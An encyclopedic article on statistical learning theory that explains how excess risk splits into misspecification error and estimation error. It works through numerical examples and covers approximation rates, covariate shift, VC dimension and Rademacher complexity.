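# Misspecification Error and Estimation Error in Machine Learning

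## Risk, capacity and the two sources of error

Machine learning fits a predictor to a set of examples and then applies it to new cases, where it almost always does worse than the best predictor anyone could write down with full knowledge of how the data arise. Misspecification error and estimation error are the two parts of that shortfall. Misspecification error occurs when the model cannot represent the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. A model flexible enough to follow the curve can still have estimation error, because ten noisy points, for example, are too few to determine which flexible curve to draw. Collecting more examples does not reduce misspecification error. A larger model reduces it but usually increases estimation error.

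The distinction belongs to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will hold for new ones.

### Loss, risk and the best possible predictor

The theory starts from an input X, an output Y, and a data source, which is a fixed probability distribution over pairs (X, Y). A learner receives a training sample of n pairs drawn independently from this source. Independence fails in some fields, such as drug discovery, where chemists select by hand the few compounds they test, and those compounds do not represent the rest (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*).

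A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. For classification, the simplest choice is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For regression, the usual choice is squared loss, (Y − f(X))². The population risk of a predictor f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a new pair (X, Y) drawn from the same distribution as the training data. We can't compute it exactly in practice because we don't know that distribution.

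The Bayes predictor is the function of X with the lowest population risk, and its risk is the Bayes risk. (The name does not imply a Bayesian method of learning.) Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60 per cent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, the best guess at that height is "male", which is wrong 40 per cent of the time. More examples would not reduce this error, but a second input, such as shoe size, might, because the Bayes risk is the lowest possible risk with the given inputs. Under squared loss, the Bayes predictor is the average of Y at each value of X, and the Bayes risk is the variance of the noise around that average. The excess risk of a predictor is its population risk minus the Bayes risk.

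Many models, language models among them, output probabilities instead of single answers, and for these the standard choice is log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9. A forecaster who announces 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.325. One who announces 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.551. The difference, 0.226, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution P and the forecast Q:

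KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, prove that whatever forecast minimises expected log loss also minimises KL divergence. The proof is one line: the two quantities differ by the expected log loss of P itself, and no choice of Q affects that. So under log loss, excess risk is simply the KL divergence from truth to prediction, averaged over inputs. The 0.325 that remains even for the perfect forecaster is the Bayes risk. Under zero-one loss the same event has a Bayes risk of 0.1, so a Bayes risk means little until one names the loss.

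### Hypothesis classes and capacity

A learner picks its predictor from a hypothesis class, the set of predictors it can output, such as all straight lines or every function that a particular neural network computes under some setting of its weights. The best-in-class predictor is the member of the class with the lowest population risk. The learner cannot identify this predictor directly, because it cannot compute population risk. It can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training sample. The member of the class with the lowest empirical risk is called the empirical risk minimiser. Least-squares fitting and maximum likelihood are both instances of empirical risk minimisation, as Vapnik points out in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*.

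A function with low empirical risk can still predict badly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a physicist who measures the force needed to drag objects of various weights over a rough surface. The measurements lie close to a straight line, which leaves small residuals. A sufficiently wiggly curve passes through every point and has an empirical risk of zero. If the true relation is the line, the curve has fitted the measurement errors and will poorly predict the force needed to drag the next object.

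The capacity of a class is how rich it is, and so how easily it can produce such a curve. For predictors with yes-or-no outputs, Vapnik measures capacity by what is now called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number h for which predictors in the class can produce all 2ʰ possible labellings of some set of h points. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can produce all eight labellings of some set of three points, but no set of four points allows all sixteen.

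Parameter count is a cruder measure of capacity, and sometimes a misleading one. In a neural network of fixed design, lowering a limit on the size of the weights shrinks the set of functions the network can compute without changing the number of weights. Vapnik varies this limit to build a nested series of classes from one network. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, 1991) lists three influences on capacity: the properties of the inputs, the structure of the classifier and the learning algorithm.

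### The two-term identity

Write b for the Bayes predictor, g for the best-in-class predictor and h for the predictor that the learner fitted to its sample. The excess risk of h is R(h) − R(b). Subtracting R(g) and adding it back changes nothing, and gives

R(h) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(h) − R(g)]

R(g) − R(b) is the misspecification error, which most textbooks call approximation error, and R(h) − R(g) is the estimation error. Neither can be negative, because b has the lowest risk of all predictors and g has the lowest risk in the class, which includes h. If the class has no best member, only a sequence of ever better ones, the limit of their risks replaces R(g).

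The derivation holds for any loss, and h does not have to be the empirical risk minimiser. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) states the same identity for an arbitrary member of the class. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write it as an average over training samples and add a further term, optimisation error, for training that stops before reaching the empirical risk minimiser.

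Misspecification error depends on the class, the data source and the loss, but not on the training sample, so it is not random. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026), a study of the type of network behind current language models, describes it as a floor on the total error that even infinitely many training examples cannot lower. If the class contains the Bayes predictor, the misspecification error is zero and the class is well-specified.

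Estimation error depends on all of those things and on the sample. Two samples of the same size from the same source give different fitted predictors and different estimation errors, which is why most results concern the average over samples. Bottou and Bousquet relate its size to the number of examples and the capacity of the class. Capacity matters because a richer class contains more predictors that fit the sample well by chance.

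Estimation error usually vanishes as the sample grows, but its definition does not require this. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, every input has the label "plus" with probability 0.9 and "minus" otherwise, and the learner gives each new input the label of its nearest training example. It errs whenever the new input's true label differs from its neighbour's, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, whatever the sample size. The Bayes predictor always predicts "plus" and errs with probability 0.1. The nearest-neighbour rule can also output this predictor, when all the training labels are plus, so its misspecification error is zero. The entire excess of 0.08 is therefore estimation error, and it persists because the learner uses only one training label for each prediction, however many it has. By contrast, the risk of an empirical risk minimiser over a class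 of finite VC dimension converges to that of the best predictor in the class as n grows.

### An example with exact numbers

For most models we can only bound the two errors, but both have exact formulas in a small regression problem. The input X is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the target function is f(x) = x, and the output Y is X plus noise with mean zero and variance 0.25. The learner divides the interval into k equal bins and predicts a constant in each, so its hypothesis class consists of step functions with k equal-width steps. To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume that every bin contains n/k of the n training examples. *V-fold cross-validation improved* (Arlot, 2008) derives both of the formulas below, using this problem with a general noise level to analyse a model selection method.

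Under squared loss the best constant for a bin is the mean of Y there, and the empirical risk minimiser puts the sample average in its place, as *Data-driven calibration of penalties for least-squares regression* (2008) sets out for any learner of this kind. Here the mean of Y in a bin is the bin's midpoint. Call the midpoint m and the fitted constant c. The miss on a new example then has three pieces:

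Y − c = (Y − X) + (X − m) + (m − c)

The prediction error is the sum of the noise, the difference X − m between the input and the middle of its bin, and the difference m − c between that middle and the fitted constant. The noise averages to zero at every X, and X − m averages to zero across the bin. Both depend only on the new example, so they are independent of the sample that determined c. The cross-products therefore have zero expectation, and the risk is the sum of the three expected squares.

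The expected square of the noise is 0.25, and that is the Bayes risk.

The expected square of X − m is the misspecification error. A uniform variable on an interval of width w has variance w²/12, and the bins have width 1/k, so

misspecification error = 1/(12k²)

This error stays above zero for any finite k, because a step function cannot match a sloped line exactly. For smooth targets other than f(x) = x, Arlot and Genuer (2014), in *Analysis of purely random forests bias*, give the leading term as the average squared slope of the target divided by 12k². Doubling the slope of a line therefore quadruples the error.

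The expected square of m − c is the estimation error. The constant c is an average of n/k outputs. Each output scatters around m with variance 0.25 + 1/(12k²), since the outputs in a bin differ both through noise and because their inputs sit at different points of the bin. Averaging n/k independent values divides the variance by n/k, and so

estimation error = k(0.25 + 1/(12k²))/n

The staircase's misfit therefore also increases the estimation error, by adding slightly to the noise. If the examples fell into bins at random, the counts would vary and the estimation error would be slightly larger, by about 0.1 per cent with two bins and 1,000 examples.

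With k = 2 and n = 1,000, the best-in-class predictor predicts 0.25 on the left half and 0.75 on the right. Noise contributes 0.25 to the risk, misspecification error 0.0208, and estimation error 0.0005. The table shows two variations on this case.

| | k = 2, n = 1,000 | k = 2, n = 10,000 | k = 20, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (Bayes risk) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Misspecification error | 0.0208 | 0.0208 | 0.0002 |
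| Estimation error | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.0050 |
| Population risk | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.255 |

Ten times as much data makes no visible difference to the third decimal place of the two-bin learner's risk, because its estimation error was already only about a fortieth of its misspecification error. Using ten times as many bins on the same data removes most of the excess risk, but it also raises the estimation error about ninefold. For any given n, there is a number of bins beyond which adding more increases the risk.

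### Origin and names

The split goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) traces it to their three-page 1968 paper, which gave conditions under which observed frequencies approach true probabilities for a whole family of events at once. According to Bottou, their 1974 book on pattern recognition and Vapnik's 1982 book used that result to divide any argument that a machine will learn into separate questions about approximation, estimation and computation. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023), however, credits the standard formula to a 1994 paper by Andrew Barron.

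Statisticians call a model misspecified when it cannot represent the process that generated the data. Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, apply the term to large neural networks, where too few parameters cause misspecification error and too few training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) cause estimation error. In their 2024 monograph, they support this use of the term by noting that larger models trained on more data have kept predicting better, which suggests that the process behind the data is more complex than any of the models.

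Some statisticians call the two parts bias and variance, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that bias and variance are only similar to these parts, not identical to them.

"Statistical error" is often another name for estimation error, but *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the largest gap between population risk and empirical risk anywhere in the hypothesis class. Twice that gap is an upper bound on the estimation error of an empirical risk minimiser, which makes it useful in proofs, but the bound can be very loose. In the bin example, the gap for predicting a constant c grows in proportion to c when c is large. If the constants have no upper limit, the statistical error in this sense is infinite, even though the estimation error of the two-bin learner is 0.0005.

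## Misspecification error: the cost of a learner that is too small

For an empirical risk minimiser over a class of finite VC dimension, misspecification error is the excess risk that remains with unlimited data. Finding its size requires knowing which predictor in the class is best and how much its risk exceeds that of the Bayes predictor.

### Squared loss: the best-in-class predictor is a projection

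Under squared loss the noise around the Bayes predictor b averages to zero at every x. The cross-product therefore vanishes, as it did in the bin example, and for every predictor f

R(f) = Bayes risk + E[(f(X) − b(X))²]

The first term does not depend on f, so the best-in-class predictor is the member of the class with the smallest squared distance from b, averaged over the distribution of inputs. This average is the misspecification error. Geometrically, the best-in-class predictor is the projection of b onto the class.

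Suppose Y = X² without noise, X is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the learner fits a straight line. The slope of the best line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which are both 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the point of means, (1/2, 1/3), so it is x − 1/6. The difference between x² and this line, x² − x + 1/6, has a mean square of 1/180, or about 0.0056. A learner with a million examples would find almost exactly this line and still have this error.

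Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, call such a leftover the nonlinearity, to distinguish it from noise. The nonlinearity is always the same at a given x, whereas noise varies. An analyst who looks only at the residuals of a fit sees the sum of the two, and standard linear regression theory treats the whole sum as noise.

### Log loss: the pseudo-true parameter

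Under log loss, excess risk is the KL divergence from the truth to the prediction, so the best predictor in the class is the one with the smallest KL divergence. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied maximum likelihood when the chosen family of distributions does not contain the real one. Berk and Huber had each studied the estimate's convergence in this case before him. White showed that, as data accumulate, the estimate converges to the parameter value that minimises the KL divergence, and he emphasised what this limit means in terms of information. Statisticians call this value pseudo-true because the family has no true one.

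Suppose someone glues two coins together so that they always land both heads or both tails, each half the time. A statistician who does not know about the glue counts the heads in each throw and models them as two independent tosses with the same chance q of heads. The expected log-likelihood is

½ ln (1 − q)² + ½ ln q² = ln [q(1 − q)]

which is largest at q = ½. At that value the model gives probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ to zero, one and two heads, when the true probabilities are ½, 0 and ½. The KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.693. The best member of the family puts half its probability on an outcome that never occurs, and every other value of q does worse.

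White also warned that the limit may or may not be correct for a particular quantity of interest. In the glued-coin example, the limit q = ½ gives the correct chance of heads for either coin, but the model's variance for the number of heads is ½, while the true variance is 1.

### How fast the error falls with more cells

The most straightforward way to add capacity is to divide the input space into cells and fit a simple function in each, as in the earlier example with bins. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube and we divide it into K equal smaller cubes, each has volume 1/K and therefore side length h = K^(−1/d).

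Inside a cell, the error depends on how smooth the target is. A target of smoothness s is one that a polynomial of degree below s can match within a small cell up to an error of at most c·hˢ, for some constant c. With s = 1 the target has a bounded slope and the learner fits a constant in each cell. With s = 2 it has bounded curvature and the learner fits a linear function. Substituting for h gives an error of at most c·K^(−s/d) at every input, and squaring gives

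misspecification error ≤ c²·K^(−2s/d)

Fitting a constant in each of K cells to the target x² on the unit interval gives an error of about 1/(9K²), and fitting a straight line in each cell gives an error of exactly 1/(180K⁴). With ten cells, these errors are about 0.0011 and 0.0000006.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive the rate this way and use it as one explanation of the power laws that researchers measure in language models. They also give a matching lower bound. If the learner uses polynomials of fixed degree on regular cells, then for the hardest target of smoothness s, the largest error over the inputs cannot shrink faster than K^(−s/d).

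The dimension d is in the denominator of the exponent, so the K needed for a given accuracy rises steeply with d. To make the bound on squared error ten times smaller, K must grow by a factor of 10^(d/2s), which the table shows.

| Input dimension d | Smoothness s = 1 | Smoothness s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 10²⁵ |

This is because a bounded slope barely constrains the target as a whole. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a function can vary independently in each small region of the cube, so a learner must in effect keep a lookup table with an entry for every region. The learner needs fewer entries when the data have more structure. Inputs with thousands of coordinates may lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions, and then the d in the rate is the dimension of the surface.

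### Barron's bound for networks with one hidden layer

A regular grid has the same cells whatever the target, but a neural network can place its units to suit the target. A network with one hidden layer of n units computes

f(x) = c₀ + Σ cₖ φ(aₖ·x + bₖ)

where the sum runs over the units and φ is a sigmoid, a bounded function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Training adjusts the direction aₖ and offset bₖ of each unit as well as its weight cₖ.

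Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured the difficulty of a target by writing it as a superposition of waves. If F(ω) is the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector ω, the measure is

C = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω

C is the total amplitude weighted by frequency, so it is large for functions that oscillate quickly. Barron proved that if C is finite, then for every n some network of n units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n on inputs in a ball of radius r, whatever their distribution. The bound is proportional to 1/n in every input dimension.

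The proof uses random sampling. Each wave varies along only one direction, so it can be built from many small steps up and down, and a steep enough sigmoid is nearly a step. Apart from a constant, the target is then a weighted average of infinitely many units, each with an output of at most 2rC. If we draw n of these units at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them, the expected value of the average is the target. Its expected squared error is the variance of one draw divided by n, which is at most (2rC)²/n. At least one set of n units must do as well as the expectation, so some network of n units meets this bound. The dimension does not appear in the bound because the error of a random average depends only on the number of draws and their spread.

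Barron also showed that being able to adjust the units is essential. With n functions fixed in advance and only their weights adjusted, the worst squared error over all targets with a given C cannot fall faster than (1/n)^(2/d). This is because the number of mutually orthogonal waves with the same frequency grows exponentially with d, and a fixed list that leaves some of them out will fit some target badly. With 20 inputs and 10,000 units, and ignoring constants, the adjustable network reaches a squared error of 0.0001, while the fixed list reaches 0.4.

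How much this helps depends on C, which can grow exponentially with d. Zhao gives a favourable example, the bell-shaped function exp(−π|x|²), for which C is at most √(2πd). Barron's bound on the unit ball is then about 25d/n, so the number of units needed grows only in proportion to d. However, the standard smoothness condition that guarantees a finite C becomes stricter as d grows, because it requires square-integrable partial derivatives up to an order just above 1 + d/2. The local rate K^(−2s/d) is also 1/K when s = d/2, so Barron's rate avoids the dimension partly by applying to a smaller set of targets. The grid is still impractical for those targets, since even two cells along each axis make 2ᵈ cells. The smoothness condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Barron lists many functions for which C stays moderate.

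The bound guarantees only that good weights exist. Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds them in time polynomial in the number of inputs. He later combined this bound with one on estimation error in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*.

### What universal approximation theorems do and do not guarantee

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube to any desired accuracy at every point. Under squared loss, the misspecification error therefore tends to zero as the layer widens, provided the Bayes predictor is continuous. The theorem does not imply that any particular network is well-specified, and it gives no upper bound on the width needed for a given accuracy.

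Zhao's construction for a single input shows how large that width can be. It places a grid on the interval and gives each grid point a unit that switches on there and adds the target's change since the previous point. If the slope never exceeds ρ, about ρ/ε units keep the error below ε everywhere. The same method in d dimensions takes about (ρ/ε)ᵈ cells. With a slope of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is ten cells for one input and ten billion for ten inputs. Universal approximation also does not imply that training will find the right weights or that a modest sample is enough to determine them.

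The arrangement of the units matters as well as their number. Zhao presents a result by Telgarsky about networks of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A handful of these units can compute a "tent" that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again. Feeding one tent's output into another gives two teeth, and each further tent doubles the number, so a chain of k tents gives 2^(k−1) teeth. For every sufficiently large L, a network with on the order of L² layers and units can compute some sawtooth of this kind exactly, while every network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units misses it by at least 1/32 on average. The deeper network therefore has zero misspecification error on this target, while the shallower networks do not, even with exponentially more units.

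### The same predictor can have different misspecification errors

The choice of recorded inputs affects the misspecification error as well as the Bayes risk. In the example of guessing a person's sex from height, the mistakes that shoe size would have prevented count towards the Bayes risk if the data omit shoe size, but towards the misspecification error if the data include it and the model ignores it. Adding a column to a dataset can therefore make a well-specified model misspecified without changing any of its predictions. Errors in the labels, as when people mark ordinary email as spam, count towards the Bayes risk; von Luxburg and Schölkopf treat them exactly like the overlap between the sexes in height.

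Misspecification error also depends on the loss. For the event with a true probability of 0.9, a class whose only member forecasts 0.6 has a misspecification error of 0.226 under log loss. Under zero-one loss its error is zero, because 0.9 and 0.6 both lead to the guess that the event will happen.

The choice of loss also affects how fast the error falls with capacity. Zhao and Ren show that the exponent 2s/d depends on using squared loss. For a loss that grows at most in proportion to the change in the prediction, such as absolute error, the same argument bounds the misspecification error only by a multiple of K^(−s/d). Log loss keeps the faster rate if every predicted probability stays above some floor δ, but the bound contains a factor 1/δ because the loss can be arbitrarily large when a predicted probability is close to zero.

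Misspecification error depends on where the inputs fall, because it is an average over them. When a line approximates x² over an interval of width w, the error is w⁴/180, so halving w makes it sixteen times smaller. Buja and colleagues point out that almost any smooth relationship looks linear over a narrow enough range. A sample of realistic size would not be enough to detect the curve there.

The best line for x² also changes with the interval: its slope is 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 3 on the interval from 1 to 2. Buja and colleagues prove that the best linear predictor depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the mean of Y is a nonlinear function of them. Two studies can therefore use the same variables and model, report different coefficients, and both be correct for their own populations. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) generalizes the result by defining a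 regression quantity as well-specified when it does not depend on the input distribution. It adds that well-specification is an ideal and that real cases differ only in their degree of misspecification.

### When the inputs change after training

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of the inputs changes between training and use but the distribution of Y at each x stays the same. For example, suppose a learner fits a line to x² on the interval from 0 to 1, then predicts on the interval from 1 to 2. With unlimited training data, it learns the line x − 1/6, but the best line for the new interval is 3x − 13/6.

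| Line | Mean squared error on 0 to 1 | Mean squared error on 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 (best on 0 to 1) | 0.0056 | 1.339 |
| 3x − 13/6 (best on 1 to 2) | 1.339 | 0.0056 |

The class has a misspecification error of 1/180 on both intervals. Yet the fitted line's error is 241 times as large on the new interval as on the old one, because training picked the wrong line for the new interval. Under the two-term identity, the extra 4/3 is estimation error, because it is the gap between the fitted line's error and that of the best line on the new interval. More examples from the old interval would not reduce it, because the usual remedy of adding data works only when the data come from the distribution on which the predictor will be used.

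A learner that fits quadratics has x² as its target on both intervals. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why this holds in general for log loss. At each x, the true conditional distribution has zero KL divergence from itself, and no other distribution can have less. If the class contains the true distribution, that distribution is the best member at every x, and therefore under every input distribution.

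With finite data, the change of interval still increases the quadratic learner's error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the excess risk of maximum likelihood is at most of order T/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Here T is the trace of a matrix that compares how strongly examples from the new and old input distributions constrain the parameters. For the quadratic learner, T is 3, the number of coefficients, if the interval stays the same, and 255 if it moves from 0–1 to 1–2. With a noise variance of 0.25 and 1,000 examples, the learner's expected squared error beyond the noise is about 0.0008 on the old interval and 0.064 on the new one. With 100,000 examples, the error on the new interval falls to about 0.0006, while the line's error stays at 1.339.

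Ge and colleagues also prove that when the model is well-specified, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case performance of maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. They argue that this case is increasingly relevant because large models can represent almost any relationship. That is reasonable for inputs like those in the training data, but a model that fits those inputs well can still fit others badly. In the example of the line, the error grows from 0.0056 to 1.339.

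The standard correction for misspecified models is to weight the examples. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that with large samples the best weight for each training example is the density of its input in the population of interest divided by its density in the training data. Suppose the training inputs are uniform from 0 to 2 and the learner will have to predict from 1 to 2. An unweighted fit gives the line 2x − 2/3, with a mean squared error of 0.089 on the upper half. The density ratio gives weight 0 to examples below 1 and weight 2 to those above it, and the weighted fit recovers the best line for the upper half, 3x − 13/6, with an error of 0.0056. However, this leaves half of the examples unused, which raises the estimation error. If the model is well-specified, weighting brings no benefit to offset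 that increase. Weighting also cannot help when the training and prediction inputs do not overlap, as when the learner trains on inputs from 0 to 1 and predicts from 1 to 2.

Weighting also requires knowledge of the new inputs. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner without it. They assume that some member of the class is within ε of the Bayes predictor at every input, so its squared error is at most ε² wherever the inputs fall. They also assume that the change multiplies the density of inputs at any point by at most C (unrelated to Barron's C). Even then, empirical risk minimisation with unlimited data can have a squared error of almost Cε² on the new inputs.

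Suppose a class contains only two predictors. The first is wrong by 0.1 at every input, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The second is exactly right on 96 per cent of the training inputs and wrong by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 4 per cent, so its mean squared error is slightly below 0.01. Empirical risk minimisation therefore picks the second. If all the new inputs then fall in that 4 per cent, making them 25 times as dense as before, the second predictor's mean squared error rises to almost 0.25, while the first's stays at 0.01.

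Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression as an alternative. It compares each candidate with every other, using only the training inputs where their predictions differ by at least a set threshold (3ε or more), and selects the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. With a threshold of 0.3, the comparison between the two predictors above ignores the 96 per cent of inputs where the second has a small advantage. On the remaining 4 per cent, their predictions differ by about 0.4 and the first has the smaller error, so the method prefers the first. In general, with enough data, the method's squared error on the new inputs is at most a constant times ε², however large C is.

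## Estimation error: the cost of too little data

An empirical risk minimiser picks the predictor that did best on its training examples, but a predictor can do well on a sample partly by luck. The resulting estimation error depends on how many predictors the learner chooses from and how many examples it has for comparing them.

### How luck picks the wrong predictor

Suppose a class contains 1,000 worthless predictors, each wrong on half of all inputs and independent of the others, and one useful predictor that is wrong on 40 per cent. The learner tries them all on 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. The useful predictor makes about 40. Each worthless predictor has only a 0.18 per cent chance of making 35 or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 83 per cent. Some worthless predictor beats the useful one about 86 per cent of the time, and the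 estimation error is then 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the useful predictor makes about 400 mistakes and the best of the others about 449, so the learner chooses correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

The law of large numbers does not prevent this, because it applies to a predictor f that someone fixed before seeing the data. For such a predictor and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the empirical risk R̂(f) is far from the population risk:

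P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the empirical and population risks of a predictor chosen in advance differ by less than 0.014 in at least 95 per cent of samples. But a learner chooses its predictor after seeing the data, and it chooses one with unusually low empirical risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme example where inputs below ½ have the label "minus" and the rest have the label "plus". One function returns the correct label for every training input and "plus" for all other inputs. Its empirical risk is zero, but its population risk is ½ however large the sample.

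### The uniform-convergence bound

The standard remedy is to control the gap between the two risks for every member of the class at once. As before, h is the fitted predictor, here the empirical risk minimiser, and g is the best-in-class predictor. The derivation begins by splitting the estimation error into three differences:

R(h) − R(g) = [R(h) − R̂(h)] + [R̂(h) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because h has the lowest empirical risk in the class, so we can drop it and keep an upper bound. Each of the other brackets is at most the largest gap between population risk and empirical risk anywhere in the class. Therefore

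estimation error ≤ 2 × max |R(f) − R̂(f)|

where the maximum runs over all f in the class. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, point out that only the first bracket really needs the maximum. The last one concerns g, which does not depend on the sample, so the ordinary law of large numbers is enough for it.

For a class of M predictors, the chance that at least one has a gap of ε or more is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 2M exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

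estimation error ≤ √(2 ln(2M/δ)/n)

With 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.046. With a million predictors, it rises only to 0.059, because M appears inside a logarithm. Halving the bound takes four times as much data. The bound can be much larger than the actual error. For the 1,001 predictors above and 1,000 examples, it is 0.146, while the average estimation error is below 0.001.

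### Infinite classes: VC dimension

Most useful classes, such as the straight lines that divide a plane, are infinite, which makes the bound with M useless. But two predictors that give the same labels to a sample have the same empirical risk on it, so for any one sample the class is in effect finite. The population risk still depends on every possible input. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample of n examples, the ghost sample. If a predictor's empirical risks on two independent samples are close, both are probably close to its population risk. Comparing the two empirical risks involves only 2n points, so the number of labellings that the class can produce on 2n points can replace M, although the constants in the bound get worse.

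This works only if that number grows more slowly than 2²ⁿ, the number of all possible labellings. Let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every way. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Sauer, and Shelah each proved that for n ≥ d the class can produce at most (en/d)ᵈ labellings of n points. The number grows exponentially up to d points and polynomially after that. A hundred points have about 10³⁰ labellings, but lines in the plane, with d = 3, can produce at most 166,751 of them. The logarithm of the number of labellings is about d ln(n/d), which gives an estimation error of order √(d ln(n/d)/n). Talagrand later removed the logarithm, leaving √(d/n).

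The VC dimension can be very different from the number of parameters. The class of functions sign(sin(wx)) has one parameter, w, but infinite VC dimension, because for any number of suitably placed points, some value of w matches any given labels. Bartlett and colleagues use this class to show that adding an arbitrarily small ripple to a rectified linear unit can raise the VC dimension of a one-parameter network from a small constant to infinity. For networks of ordinary rectified linear units with p parameters and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension grows like pL, up to logarithmic factors.

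### Rademacher complexity

Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity takes into account where the inputs fall. It measures how well the class can fit random labels. Each input gets a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each sample and set of signs, we find the member of the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and the complexity is the average of that agreement over samples and signs.

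Rademacher complexity = E max (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(Xᵢ)

For a single predictor this is zero. For a class that can fit any labels it is 1.

A learner that divides an interval into 100 equal bins and predicts plus or minus in each has a VC dimension of 100. If 10,000 examples with random signs are spread evenly over the bins, each bin gets 100 of them. The best label for a bin is the majority sign, which leads by about 8 on average, so the empirical Rademacher complexity is about 0.08. If the examples are spread evenly over only four of the bins, each of those gets 2,500, the majority leads by about 40, and the complexity drops to about 0.016, although the VC dimension is still 100.

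The Rademacher complexity closely tracks the largest gap when it is computed from the predictors' losses instead of their outputs. Bartlett and colleagues show that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity and at least half of it minus a term of order 1/√n. They also give a bound for networks with one hidden layer that does not depend on the number of units. If the absolute output weights sum to at most 1, the absolute input weights of each unit sum to at most B, and each of m inputs lies between −1 and 1, then the complexity is at most B√(2 ln(2m)/n). With B = 1, 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.039.

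### Slow and fast rates

Estimation error often shrinks faster than √(d/n). *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) reports that Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book already had a slow bound of order 1/√n and a fast one of order 1/n, which applied when some member of the class predicts perfectly.

The bound is tighter in that noiseless, well-specified case because a predictor with population risk ε gets all n training examples right with probability only (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nε). So in a class of M predictors, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor with no training mistakes has a risk below ln(M/δ)/n. For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.001, compared with 0.046 for the general bound. For a class of VC dimension d, the corresponding rate is d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

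Noise slows learning because it makes it harder to tell which predictor is better. To choose between some f and the best-in-class g, the learner compares their average losses on the sample. If the difference between their losses has variance V on a single example, the average difference over n examples has a standard deviation of √(V/n). If f's risk exceeds g's by E, f can therefore have the lower average loss by chance only if E is at most a few times √(V/n). When V stays constant as E shrinks, this allows an E of order 1/√n. But if V is at most cE for some constant c, so that predictors nearly as good as g also have nearly the same losses, then E can be at most of order √(cE/n), which means it is at most of order c/n.

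This is the Bernstein condition, which strictly bounds the mean square of the loss difference, not its variance. The condition explains the noiseless case, where g makes no errors. The loss difference is then always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square and c = 1.

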